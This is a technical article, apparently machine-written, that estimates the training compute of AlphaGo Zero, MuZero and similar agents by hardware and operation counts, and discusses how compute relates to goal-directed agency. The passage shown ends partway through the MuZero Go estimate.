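# Training compute of high-agency game-playing and robot control agents

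## What training compute measures and what the claim about agency says

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers can use it to compare systems as different as a program that plays Go and one that writes essays, because both are produced by very long sequences of multiplications and additions. Some laws and proposals also set requirements for models whose training compute exceeds a given amount.

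Between 2017 and 2023, a few laboratories trained agents that matched or beat leading humans at board games, video games and racing. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. These agents pursued an outcome over long sequences of decisions, usually against opponents trying to prevent it. Strong goal-directed behaviour may therefore take only a modest amount of computation, at least compared with training today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Testing this requires a consistent way to count computation and a definition of agency that researchers can check by observation.

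### The six agents and how they learn

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. MuZero (DeepMind, 2019) mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games by learning its own model of each game and planning with it. AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players run an economy and an army at once while most of the map is hidden. OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019) beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Gran Turismo Sophy (Sony AI, 2022) beat some of the best human players of the driving simulator Gran Turismo. Swift (University of Zurich, 2023) flew a real quadcopter through a course of gates and won most of its races against three human champions.

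All six agents learned mainly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or a running score for progress along a track. Training produces a policy, a function that turns the agent's observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that training changes a little at a time. The Go, StarCraft and Dota agents practised by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so their opponents improved as they did.

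AlphaGo Zero and MuZero also use tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search follows promising moves to a new position, runs the network there, uses the new estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there, and starts again from the current position. After a fixed number of these steps, the agent picks a move, favouring those the search visited most. In AlphaGo Zero, training also shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

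Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP counts the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Older publications often use the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. Some authors count that pair as one operation, while chip makers count it as two, so a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of two.

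### What counts as goal-directed agency

Definitions of agency differ mainly in how strict they are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to imitate human text does not, though later training on instructions and human ratings typically gives it goals. Even a weak chess program meets this definition as fully as a champion does. This is consistent with the paper's distinction between goal-directedness and intelligence, but it makes the definition useless for ranking agents.

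*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a more formal test, which counts a policy as goal-directed if it is well described as near-optimal for many sparse reward functions. A sparse reward is one that arrives rarely, such as at the end of a game. The paper also notes that earlier formal definitions are hard to compute and have mostly been applied only to toy problems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith informally counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, but allows that planning can happen in separate episodes and never become open-ended.

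A working definition is enough for the six agents. Goal-directed agency means choosing actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, and adjusting when circumstances or opponents interfere. Four of its features can be measured.

- Length of horizon is the number of decisions, or the stretch of time, between an action and the outcome it serves.
- Adaptation to opponents shows in results against players whose methods the agent did not meet in training.
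- Recovery from disturbance shows when something knocks the agent off course and it still reaches the goal. Boddy and Joseph, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, have a close counterpart in "goal persistence", the continued pursuit of a goal past obstacles by changing strategy.
- Range of tasks is the number of different jobs that one trained agent can do without further training.

The agents are far from uniformly strong across the dimensions of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change in the world), goal complexity and generality. It gives AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, 3 for autonomy, 2 for goal complexity, and 1 each for efficacy and generality. Calling such a system "high-agency" therefore requires a definition that gives depth of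 skill more weight than breadth.

Some of those grades reflect the setting more than the agent. The efficacy grade is low because a Go board is a simulated space with fixed rules. An agent with equally limited powers in physical space, where Swift flies, would get a 3. The goal-complexity grade is more debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 2 because it has a single aim, winning, which it reaches through a complex sequence of moves. They give a 3 to agents that break a goal into subgoals. Winning at StarCraft II is also a single aim, but it requires scouting, an economy and an army. Observers cannot tell from a record of the match whether the network represents these as subgoals, though they can measure horizon and recovery more easily from outside.

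"Autonomy" can refer to how an agent learns as well as to its freedom of action. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces much of the literature back to a criterion in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook: an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games, is more autonomous than AlphaStar, which began by imitating human players. The difference also affects training compute, since human examples can replace a great deal of trial and error.

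### The narrow claim and the general claim

People often combine two claims about training compute. The narrow claim is that expert goal pursuit inside one fixed task needs far less training compute than a frontier language model of 2026. The general claim is that goal pursuit across unfamiliar, open-ended tasks also needs little compute. The six agents are direct evidence on the narrow claim. They bear on the general claim only if we assume that what worked inside a game would work outside one.

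*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written by Eliezer Yudkowsky and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, makes an early claim similar to the narrow one. Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), contained no handcrafted features and became superhuman after three days of self-play. He was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress in AI to depend on accumulated domain knowledge and on specialised components from many firms, whereas AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge.

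The argument is more about speed and simplicity of design than about the number of operations. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that permits self-play. The second concession limits how far the result generalizes. Self-play in Go requires almost nothing beyond computation and provides unlimited practice, exact rules and an unambiguous score, whereas someone starting a company has none of these. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn quickly, and treated it as an assumption that later evidence might overturn.

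Steven Byrnes (2025) defends the general claim more explicitly in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Byrnes puts the requirement at a thousandth of the training compute that went into language models in 2022. Byrnes argues that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm, that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general ability exists, and believes that language models lack it. Since different learning algorithms have different curves of performance against compute, the curves for language models would not set a minimum for the compute the new algorithm needs.

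That last step shows only that a new algorithm could need less compute, while the conclusion requires that it need a thousand times less. For the size of the gap, Byrnes relies on a companion post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which treats the human brain's computation as a good upper bound and acknowledges a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, that is orders of magnitude higher. The argument depends little on game-playing agents, so AlphaGo Zero's training compute would not settle whether Byrnes is right.

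Different evidence would count against each claim. The narrow claim would fail if the agents' total training compute came close to that of frontier language models and experiments showed that no smaller run could reach the same strength. The second condition is necessary because a large run may have used more compute than it needed. The claim would also be much less interesting if the agents' skill collapsed as soon as an opponent or a track differed slightly from those in training, because the small amount of compute would then have produced a drilled routine that hardly counts as goal pursuit.

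The strongest evidence against the general claim would be a compute requirement that rises steeply as tasks become longer or more varied. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* discusses a conjecture of this type, that the compute needed for training depends on the length of a task's horizon. Predicting the next word of a text has a horizon of one, because the answer is available immediately. The result of a game is known only after many moves, and the result of a business plan only after years. If the conjecture holds, learning to carry out years-long projects by direct trial and error would take a great deal of compute, even if learning Go took little. Byrnes's own version of the claim is harder to refute, since it concerns an algorithm that nobody has found and that Byrnes expected, in 2025, to take probably 5 to 25 years. One part could be tested sooner, because Byrnes also predicts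 that language models will never found and grow a large company without human help. If they did, the main reason for expecting a different algorithm would weaken, though it would remain an open question how much compute the most efficient method needs.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish their total training compute, but outsiders have to reconstruct it for the rest. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, described the two standard methods in 2018, and later work has refined them.

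The hardware estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, and it is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute of AI models, puts typical values for large distributed runs at 30–50% on its methods page, *Estimation*. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, and collect reported values from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that learn from a stored dataset. The usual percentages are less reliable for reinforcement learning, where utilisation may well be lower if chips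 have to wait for a game engine.

The operation count starts from the network:

training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × passes through the data

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It takes about 2 FLOP per connection, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. To learn from an example, the computer must then run a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much, and the two passes together take about three times as much.

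The two methods give similar results for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. It trained for about 5.5 days on two graphics cards with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each. At 33% utilisation, that gives 2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 seconds × 0.33, or about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations gives 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3, or about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. When Sevilla and colleagues compared the methods on several models, the results differed by up to a factor of 1.7.

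For language models, a rule of thumb estimates the operation count as 6 × parameters × words or word fragments of training text. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, applies it to Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, and gets roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule is unreliable for game-playing networks. Many of them are convolutional, meaning they slide a small filter across the whole board or screen and use the same weights at every point. On a Go board of 361 points, each weight is used about 361 times per forward pass, so a count based on parameters would be too low by about that factor. Networks with a memory, such as those in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, run once for every time step, so the count has to include every step.

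The published guidance contains an error in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's table of compute per layer and the guide by Sevilla and colleagues both give a formula for convolutional layers that omits the filter size, as if every output point were connected to every input point. For a 3 × 3 filter on a Go board, the result is about 40 times too high. OpenAI's calculation for DQN, an early Atari-playing network from DeepMind, includes the filter size and is the version to follow.

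Epoch AI gives its records confidence labels, each of which represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude. A hardware estimate in which utilisation is the only guess counts as Confident. Doubt about the number format, which can change a chip's speed by a factor of four, may lower the label to Likely. Estimates based on credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time are usually Speculative, as with GPT-4. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, notes that the label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more certain than its label indicates.

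### Learning, acting and simulator compute

Both methods were developed around networks that learn from a fixed dataset, where nearly all the compute is used to update weights. An agent has to produce its own data by playing, so its training compute has three components. Learning compute updates the weights. Acting compute runs the network to choose actions while the agent gathers experience, and includes any tree search. Simulator compute runs the game or physics model in which the agent practises.

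Leaving out the compute an agent uses to choose actions sometimes makes little difference to an estimate of training compute. OpenAI's estimate for DQN includes 5 million updates on batches of 32 examples but not the compute used to play. Each update takes as much compute as 32 × 3 = 96 forward passes, and choosing an action takes one, so even several actions per update would add only a few per cent.

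Tree search reverses the proportions. Suppose a hypothetical board-game agent has a network that uses 10^9 FLOP per forward pass. It plays 10 million games of 100 moves each and learns once from each of the 10^9 positions. Before every move, it runs 1,000 search steps with one forward pass each.

| | 1,000 search steps per move | No search |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 10^9 moves × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^21 FLOP | 10^9 moves × 10^9 = 10^18 FLOP |
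| Learning | 10^9 positions × 3 × 10^9 = 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Acting as share of total | 99.7% | 25% |

With search, acting takes 333 times as much compute as learning. On 100 chips with a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the play would take almost three days and the weight updates twelve and a half minutes. The ratio of acting to learning doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of games. In general it is S / 3R, where S is the number of search steps per move and R is the number of times the agent learns from each position. Learning from every position ten times would lower the ratio to 33.

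In this example, an estimate that counted only the weight updates would be too low by a factor of more than 300, far outside even the Speculative band. The bands describe uncertainty about the inputs to a calculation and don't account for missing terms. Hardware estimates can also be too low if a publication lists the chips used for learning but omits those used for playing.

The four TPUs in Yudkowsky's account of AlphaGo Zero, for example, were the machine on which the finished program played its matches. The online essay *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* checks whether one such machine could also have produced the training games. At 0.4 seconds a move, it could make 648,000 moves in three days, but DeepMind reported 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is close to a billion moves, or the output of some 1,500 machines. The three-day training time therefore gives little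 indication of the amount of computation.

Simulator compute is the hardest component to estimate. For Go it is negligible, because updating a board takes almost no arithmetic. A modern video game or a model of a drone's aerodynamics takes far more, and much of that work runs on CPUs and is poorly measured in FLOP. An operation count leaves out the simulator because it is based on the network's connections. A hardware estimate can include the simulator if the publication lists the processors, but the guess about utilisation is cruder. OpenAI assumed 17% for CPUs and 33% for GPUs.

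None of the three includes the computation an agent performs after training. AlphaGo Zero still searches during every match, which makes it play better. Osogami argues on these grounds that training compute is a poor guide to agents whose ability comes largely from reasoning and planning at run time, and adds that the boundary between training and run-time compute becomes unclear when an agent learns from the results of its own search. Osogami is discussing language-model agents, but AlphaGo Zero already learned this way. Its search steps count as training compute during self-play but not during a tournament.

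### One run, a research programme and the least that would do

Published totals normally cover only the run that produced the final agent. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) records only that run, because papers seldom report the trials, failed versions and adjustments that came before it. The omitted compute can be large. One of OpenAI's worked examples is a neural architecture search, which trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design. Training one candidate took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the search trained 12,800 of them, for a total of about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI counted them all because the search was the method under study, but the usual convention would have counted only one if a human team had tried the candidates by hand.

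Copying a known agent takes roughly the compute of its final training run. The compute used to discover the agent covers the whole research programme, including discarded trials, and the best source for that total is usually a remark in a paper or an interview. Comparisons with language models are fairest when both sides count only the final run, since language model developers also discard many trials.

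Even an exact total measures only the compute a team used, which can be well above what the task required. The compute used to train game-playing agents has varied widely. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent growth over time among the 13 game systems in their data, and they suggest that different games may follow different scaling laws or that the field has not pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) offer a measure closer to what a task requires, "intrinsic performance", which is the minimum compute needed to reach a given score across a family of models of different sizes. Finding it takes many training runs, which is practical for small games but rarely for an agent like AlphaStar. For the large agents, the published total is an upper bound on the compute required, so a single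 low-compute run can establish the narrow claim for its task, but a high-compute run does not settle it.

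## Board games and Atari: AlphaGo Zero and MuZero

Of the six agents, only AlphaGo Zero and MuZero use tree search, which makes their training compute easy to underestimate. AlphaGo Zero's longest run took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, of which updating the network's weights accounted for only about 0.2%. MuZero took a few times 10^20 FLOP for a single Atari game and between 3 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP for Go. DeepMind's papers don't state total training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from what the papers report about the networks, games and chips.

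### How AlphaGo Zero learns

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes three processes that run at the same time during AlphaGo Zero's training. One plays practice games, one trains the network on those games, and one tests each new version of the network.

The network takes 17 grids as input, each with 19 × 19 points. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows which colour is to move. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules of Go forbid certain repetitions. It outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (every point on the board, plus passing) and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

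Before each move of a practice game, the program carries out 1,600 search steps, which the paper calls simulations. Each step follows moves that the search has already examined, and at every position along the way the program takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the search has found beyond that move, and U is a bonus for exploration:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

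P is the network's own probability for the move and c is a constant. The bonus is large for a move that has a high P but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network once and updates Q for every move on the path. Choosing a single move in a practice game takes about 1,600 of these forward passes.

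For the first 30 moves of a game, the program then picks each move at random in proportion to its visit count, so that games differ. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position, so that the search may try any legal move. When the game is over, the program stores, for each position, the board, the share of visits that each move received (π), and the result for the player to move (z, +1 or −1).

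The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions from the most recent 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's predicted value, p its move probabilities and θ its weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's visit shares, and the third penalises large weights. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone. The network therefore improves by copying the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. Training stays aimed at winning because the result z comes from the game's rules rather than the network's own predictions.

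After every 1,000 weight updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. It must win more than 55% of them to replace that network in generating practice games.

The design still includes some human knowledge. The program contains the rules of Go, including how to score a finished game, and the network's grid shape matches the board. Training also uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. Silver and colleagues gave the program no opening sequences, tactical patterns or rule against obviously bad moves.

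### The three-day and forty-day runs

DeepMind reported two AlphaGo Zero training runs, both starting from random play. The shorter one lasted about three days, produced 4.9 million practice games and updated the weights on 700,000 batches. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time limits used in the Lee Sedol match.

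The longer run used a network about twice as deep and lasted about 40 days. It generated 29 million games and trained the network on 3.1 million batches. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master, which had defeated top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features.

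Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games. With five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144. After forty days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 without any search, which is close to AlphaGo Fan's rating. Searching during the match added about 2,100 points.

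AlphaGo Zero's reported matches were against other programs, so its superiority to humans is an inference from these results. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record makes the inference strong for ordinary play, but later attacks on other Go programs have shown that a program with a very high rating can still have exploitable weaknesses.

### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

The operation count starts with one forward pass. Almost all of the network consists of residual blocks, each of which has two convolutional layers and adds the block's input back to its output. Every such layer applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 points to 256 input grids, at all 361 points of the board:

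361 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 2 = 4.26 × 10^8 FLOP

Silver and colleagues call the larger network a 40-block network, but their detailed description lists an opening convolution and 39 residual blocks, which contain 78 layers of this size. Those 78 layers need 3.32 × 10^10 FLOP per pass, and the opening layer and the two outputs add less than 0.1%. Counting 40 full blocks would give 3.4 × 10^10, a negligible difference. The smaller network has 19 residual blocks and needs 1.62 × 10^10 FLOP per pass.

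For self-play in the 40-day run, the count is

29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 search steps × 3.32 × 10^10 FLOP = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Learning takes three times the compute of a forward pass for each position:

3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.32 × 10^10 FLOP = 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Acting therefore took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning. The games that test new versions also use search. The 3.1 million updates produced 3,100 versions, each tested in 400 games, for a total of 1.24 million games. Testing took about 20 times as much compute as learning.

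| | 3-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 19 | 39 |
| FLOP per forward pass | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| Self-play | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Testing new versions | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Learning | 7 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Total FLOP | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Learning as share of total | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Self-play comes to 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP a day in the shorter run and 7.7 × 10^21 in the longer run. The longer run produced fewer than half as many games per day, but each evaluation took twice the compute. We would expect similar daily totals if DeepMind used roughly the same pool of machines for both runs, and the similarity makes it less likely that one of the reported inputs is badly wrong.

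Game length is the least certain input, and the figure of 200 moves is an assumption. Stooke and Abbeel's slides on large-scale reinforcement learning, *Doing More with More* (2019), use about 150, which would reduce the 40-day total to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The program shortened games by resigning when it was clearly losing, but it played 10% of games to the end to check that it was not resigning too early. The experiment capped games at 722 moves, so a higher average length could not raise the total above about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

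Two features of the search could lower the count. After each move, the program keeps the part of the search tree that follows from that move, so some positions have already been evaluated when the next search begins. If the 1,600 steps included those carried over from the previous search, there would be fewer new forward passes. The 40-day version also had a transposition table, which stores evaluated positions so that the program can reuse their evaluations when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Given these uncertainties, a range of 1.5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP is reasonable.

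An estimate based on the reported training hardware could easily be too low by a factor of several hundred. Silver and colleagues list 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers for updating the weights, and Stooke and Abbeel's summary describes AlphaGo Zero as trained on that equipment. Spread over 64 GPUs and 40 days, the learning compute in the table comes to about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, a normal rate for chips of the period. The GPUs therefore account for the learning and almost nothing else, and the machines that played the practice and test games did more than 99% of the arithmetic.

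### Why other estimates differ

*AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) reports that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It puts AlexNet at 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, which implies at least 1,740 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for AlphaGo Zero. The count above gives about 3,700 petaFLOP/s-days, slightly more than twice that minimum.

OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, so the figures are compatible, but the gap might come from counting each multiply-add as one operation. That would halve the total in the table to about 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, very close to OpenAI's value. OpenAI's stated rule was to count the multiplication and addition separately, so this would have been an error in one calculation rather than a difference of convention. Heavy reuse of the search tree could also explain the gap. Shorter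 games are a less likely explanation, because they would have to average under 100 moves. The article's worked examples don't include AlphaGo Zero, so the cause remains uncertain.

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) gives a third estimate between these two, roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues report that the most compute-intensive model of 2020, GPT-3, needed only 1.5 times as much according to the same analysis. Epoch AI's researchers also place AlphaGo Zero in this range. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) report in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to exceed 10^23 FLOP, and that both took more than ten times as much compute as any model before them.

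AlphaGo Zero used a lot of compute by the standards of 2017. It is evidence that strong agency needs little compute only if "little" means much less than later language models used.

### How much of the compute was necessary

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go with far less compute than the 40-day total. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol, halfway through the three-day run. If the machines worked at a steady rate, it had used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by then, roughly 1/24 of the 40-day total. With the additional compute, the longer run produced a program that also beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against human professionals.

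Training on human games could have replaced some of this compute. It produced a good player with very little compute, but surpassing that player took search. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design, without search, to predict moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server. Its schedule ended at 800,000 updates, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP if the batch size was the same. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54% right compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours, by which time self-play had used around 100 times as much compute.

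Network design also affected playing strength. When Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games, residual blocks raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points compared with the older convolutional design. Using one network instead of two to predict move probabilities and the value of a position added about another 600. A team with the 2016 design would therefore have needed more compute, or more search at match time, to play equally well. Efficiency continued to improve after 2017, and Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that it improved faster in Go than in image recognition.

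The published runs also depended on earlier runs. DeepMind tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run. Adding the three-day run would raise the 40-day total by only 8%, but Stooke and Abbeel note that research projects of this kind need significant multiples of the compute they list.

### How MuZero plans without the rules

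AlphaGo Zero's search relies on a perfect simulator, which applies the rules of Go to a possible move and returns the exact position that would follow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero, but AlphaZero still had the rules of each game. Few situations outside board games come with a perfect simulator.

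MuZero replaces the simulator with a model that it learns. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the network into three functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into an internal state, which is a set of numbers.
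- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns the next internal state and the reward that the action would bring.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does.

Before acting, MuZero runs the representation function once on its observations, then searches entirely over internal states. Each search step chooses a path through the tree much as AlphaGo Zero does, applies the dynamics function once to predict the result of the next action, and applies the prediction function to evaluate that result. MuZero is given the list of legal moves only for the actual position, so further ahead it can search illegal moves or continue past the end of a game. In practice, the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

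MuZero trains the three functions together. It takes a stored position and the five actions that followed, and applies the dynamics function once for each action. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with later results, and the predicted move probabilities with the search's choices. The loss measures only these predictions, which the program uses to choose actions, so an internal state doesn't have to resemble a board or screen, or contain enough information to redraw one.

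MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go, even though its network had 16 residual blocks and AlphaZero's had 20. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. Although MuZero's learned model was trained with searches lasting about 0.1 seconds, MuZero played as well as a program that used the true rules when both searched for up to 10 seconds a move.

The same method set a record median score of 2,041% across 57 Atari games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. The previous best agent, R2D2, learned without planning and had reached 1,921%. R2D2 trained for five days and MuZero for 12 hours. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games.

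### MuZero's compute on Atari

For each Atari game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 40 third-generation TPUs for 12 hours, 8 for learning and 32 for playing. A board of this generation carries four chips, and alexlyzhov's calculations give it a peak speed of 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If each of the 40 TPUs was a board, the hardware estimate at 33% utilisation is

40 × 43,200 seconds × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

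An operation count can test this. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, one pass of the representation function takes about 1.0 × 10^10 FLOP because it processes whole screens, while one pass of the dynamics function takes 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP because it works on a 6 × 6 grid. MuZero played 20 billion frames of each game. If it chose an action every fourth frame, as it did in DeepMind's evaluation, it made 5 billion decisions, each with 50 search steps.

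| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 5 × 10^9 decisions × (1.0 × 10^10 + 50 × 1.4 × 10^9) | 4.0 × 10^20 |
| Learning | 1 million batches × 1,024 × 3 × (1.0 × 10^10 + 5 × 1.4 × 10^9) | 5 × 10^19 |
| Total | | 4.5 × 10^20 |

The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 1.9. They would agree if the TPUs had run at 63% utilisation instead of 33%, which is high but possible for such regular arithmetic. The paper's TPUs must be boards, because forty single chips could have performed only 1.8 × 10^20 operations in 12 hours even at full speed, less than half the operation count.

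Either of two mistakes can produce a much lower total for MuZero. Treating each TPU as a single chip gives 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and counting only the weight updates gives 5 × 10^19 FLOP. A figure of around 5 × 10^19 FLOP for MuZero can therefore refer only to one Atari game, and it probably omits most of the training compute even for that game. It would be hundreds of times too low for Go.

Search takes a smaller share of the compute in Atari than in Go. Learning takes about 12% of the total, compared with 0.2% for AlphaGo Zero, because MuZero uses 50 search steps per decision instead of 1,600 and each step takes little compute. Some games may need fewer than 50. In experiments on Ms. Pacman, MuZero still learned an effective policy with six search steps per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. By the figures above, this would reduce the compute for each decision by three quarters.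 However, versions with more search improved faster and scored higher, and a version that learned without search, by a method like R2D2's, ended with a much lower score.

After training, additional search helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped rising at about 100 search steps, while playing strength in Go kept increasing with longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned model is less accurate for Atari. MuZero also played Atari well with just one search step, which shows that the network itself had learned much of what search provides.

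A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames per game, one hundredth of the usual amount. It searches old positions again with the latest network, which yields better targets without new play. This reduces the experience needed, but not clearly the compute. Training still took 12 hours and a million updates, 80% of which relied on a fresh search.

### MuZero's compute on Go

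For each board game, DeepMind trained MuZero with 16 TPUs for learning and 1,000 for self-play. At 33% utilisation, these would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations a day. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not say how many days the Go run lasted, so the number of chips is not enough to calculate its total compute.

The amount of learning provides a way to infer the time. MuZero trained on a million batches of 2,048 positions, with one pass of the representation function and five of the dynamics function for each. In Go each of these passes takes about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so learning came to

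10^6 × 2,048 × 3 × 6 × 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP = 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The same kind of count gives 36% utilisation for the eight learning TPUs in the Atari runs. At that utilisation, 16 TPUs would have needed about 2.4 days for the Go training. If the 1,000 self-play TPUs ran for the same 2.4 days, they performed 3 × 10^22 operations at 33% utilisation, or 6 × 10^22 at 69%, the utilisation that the Atari count implies for self-play.

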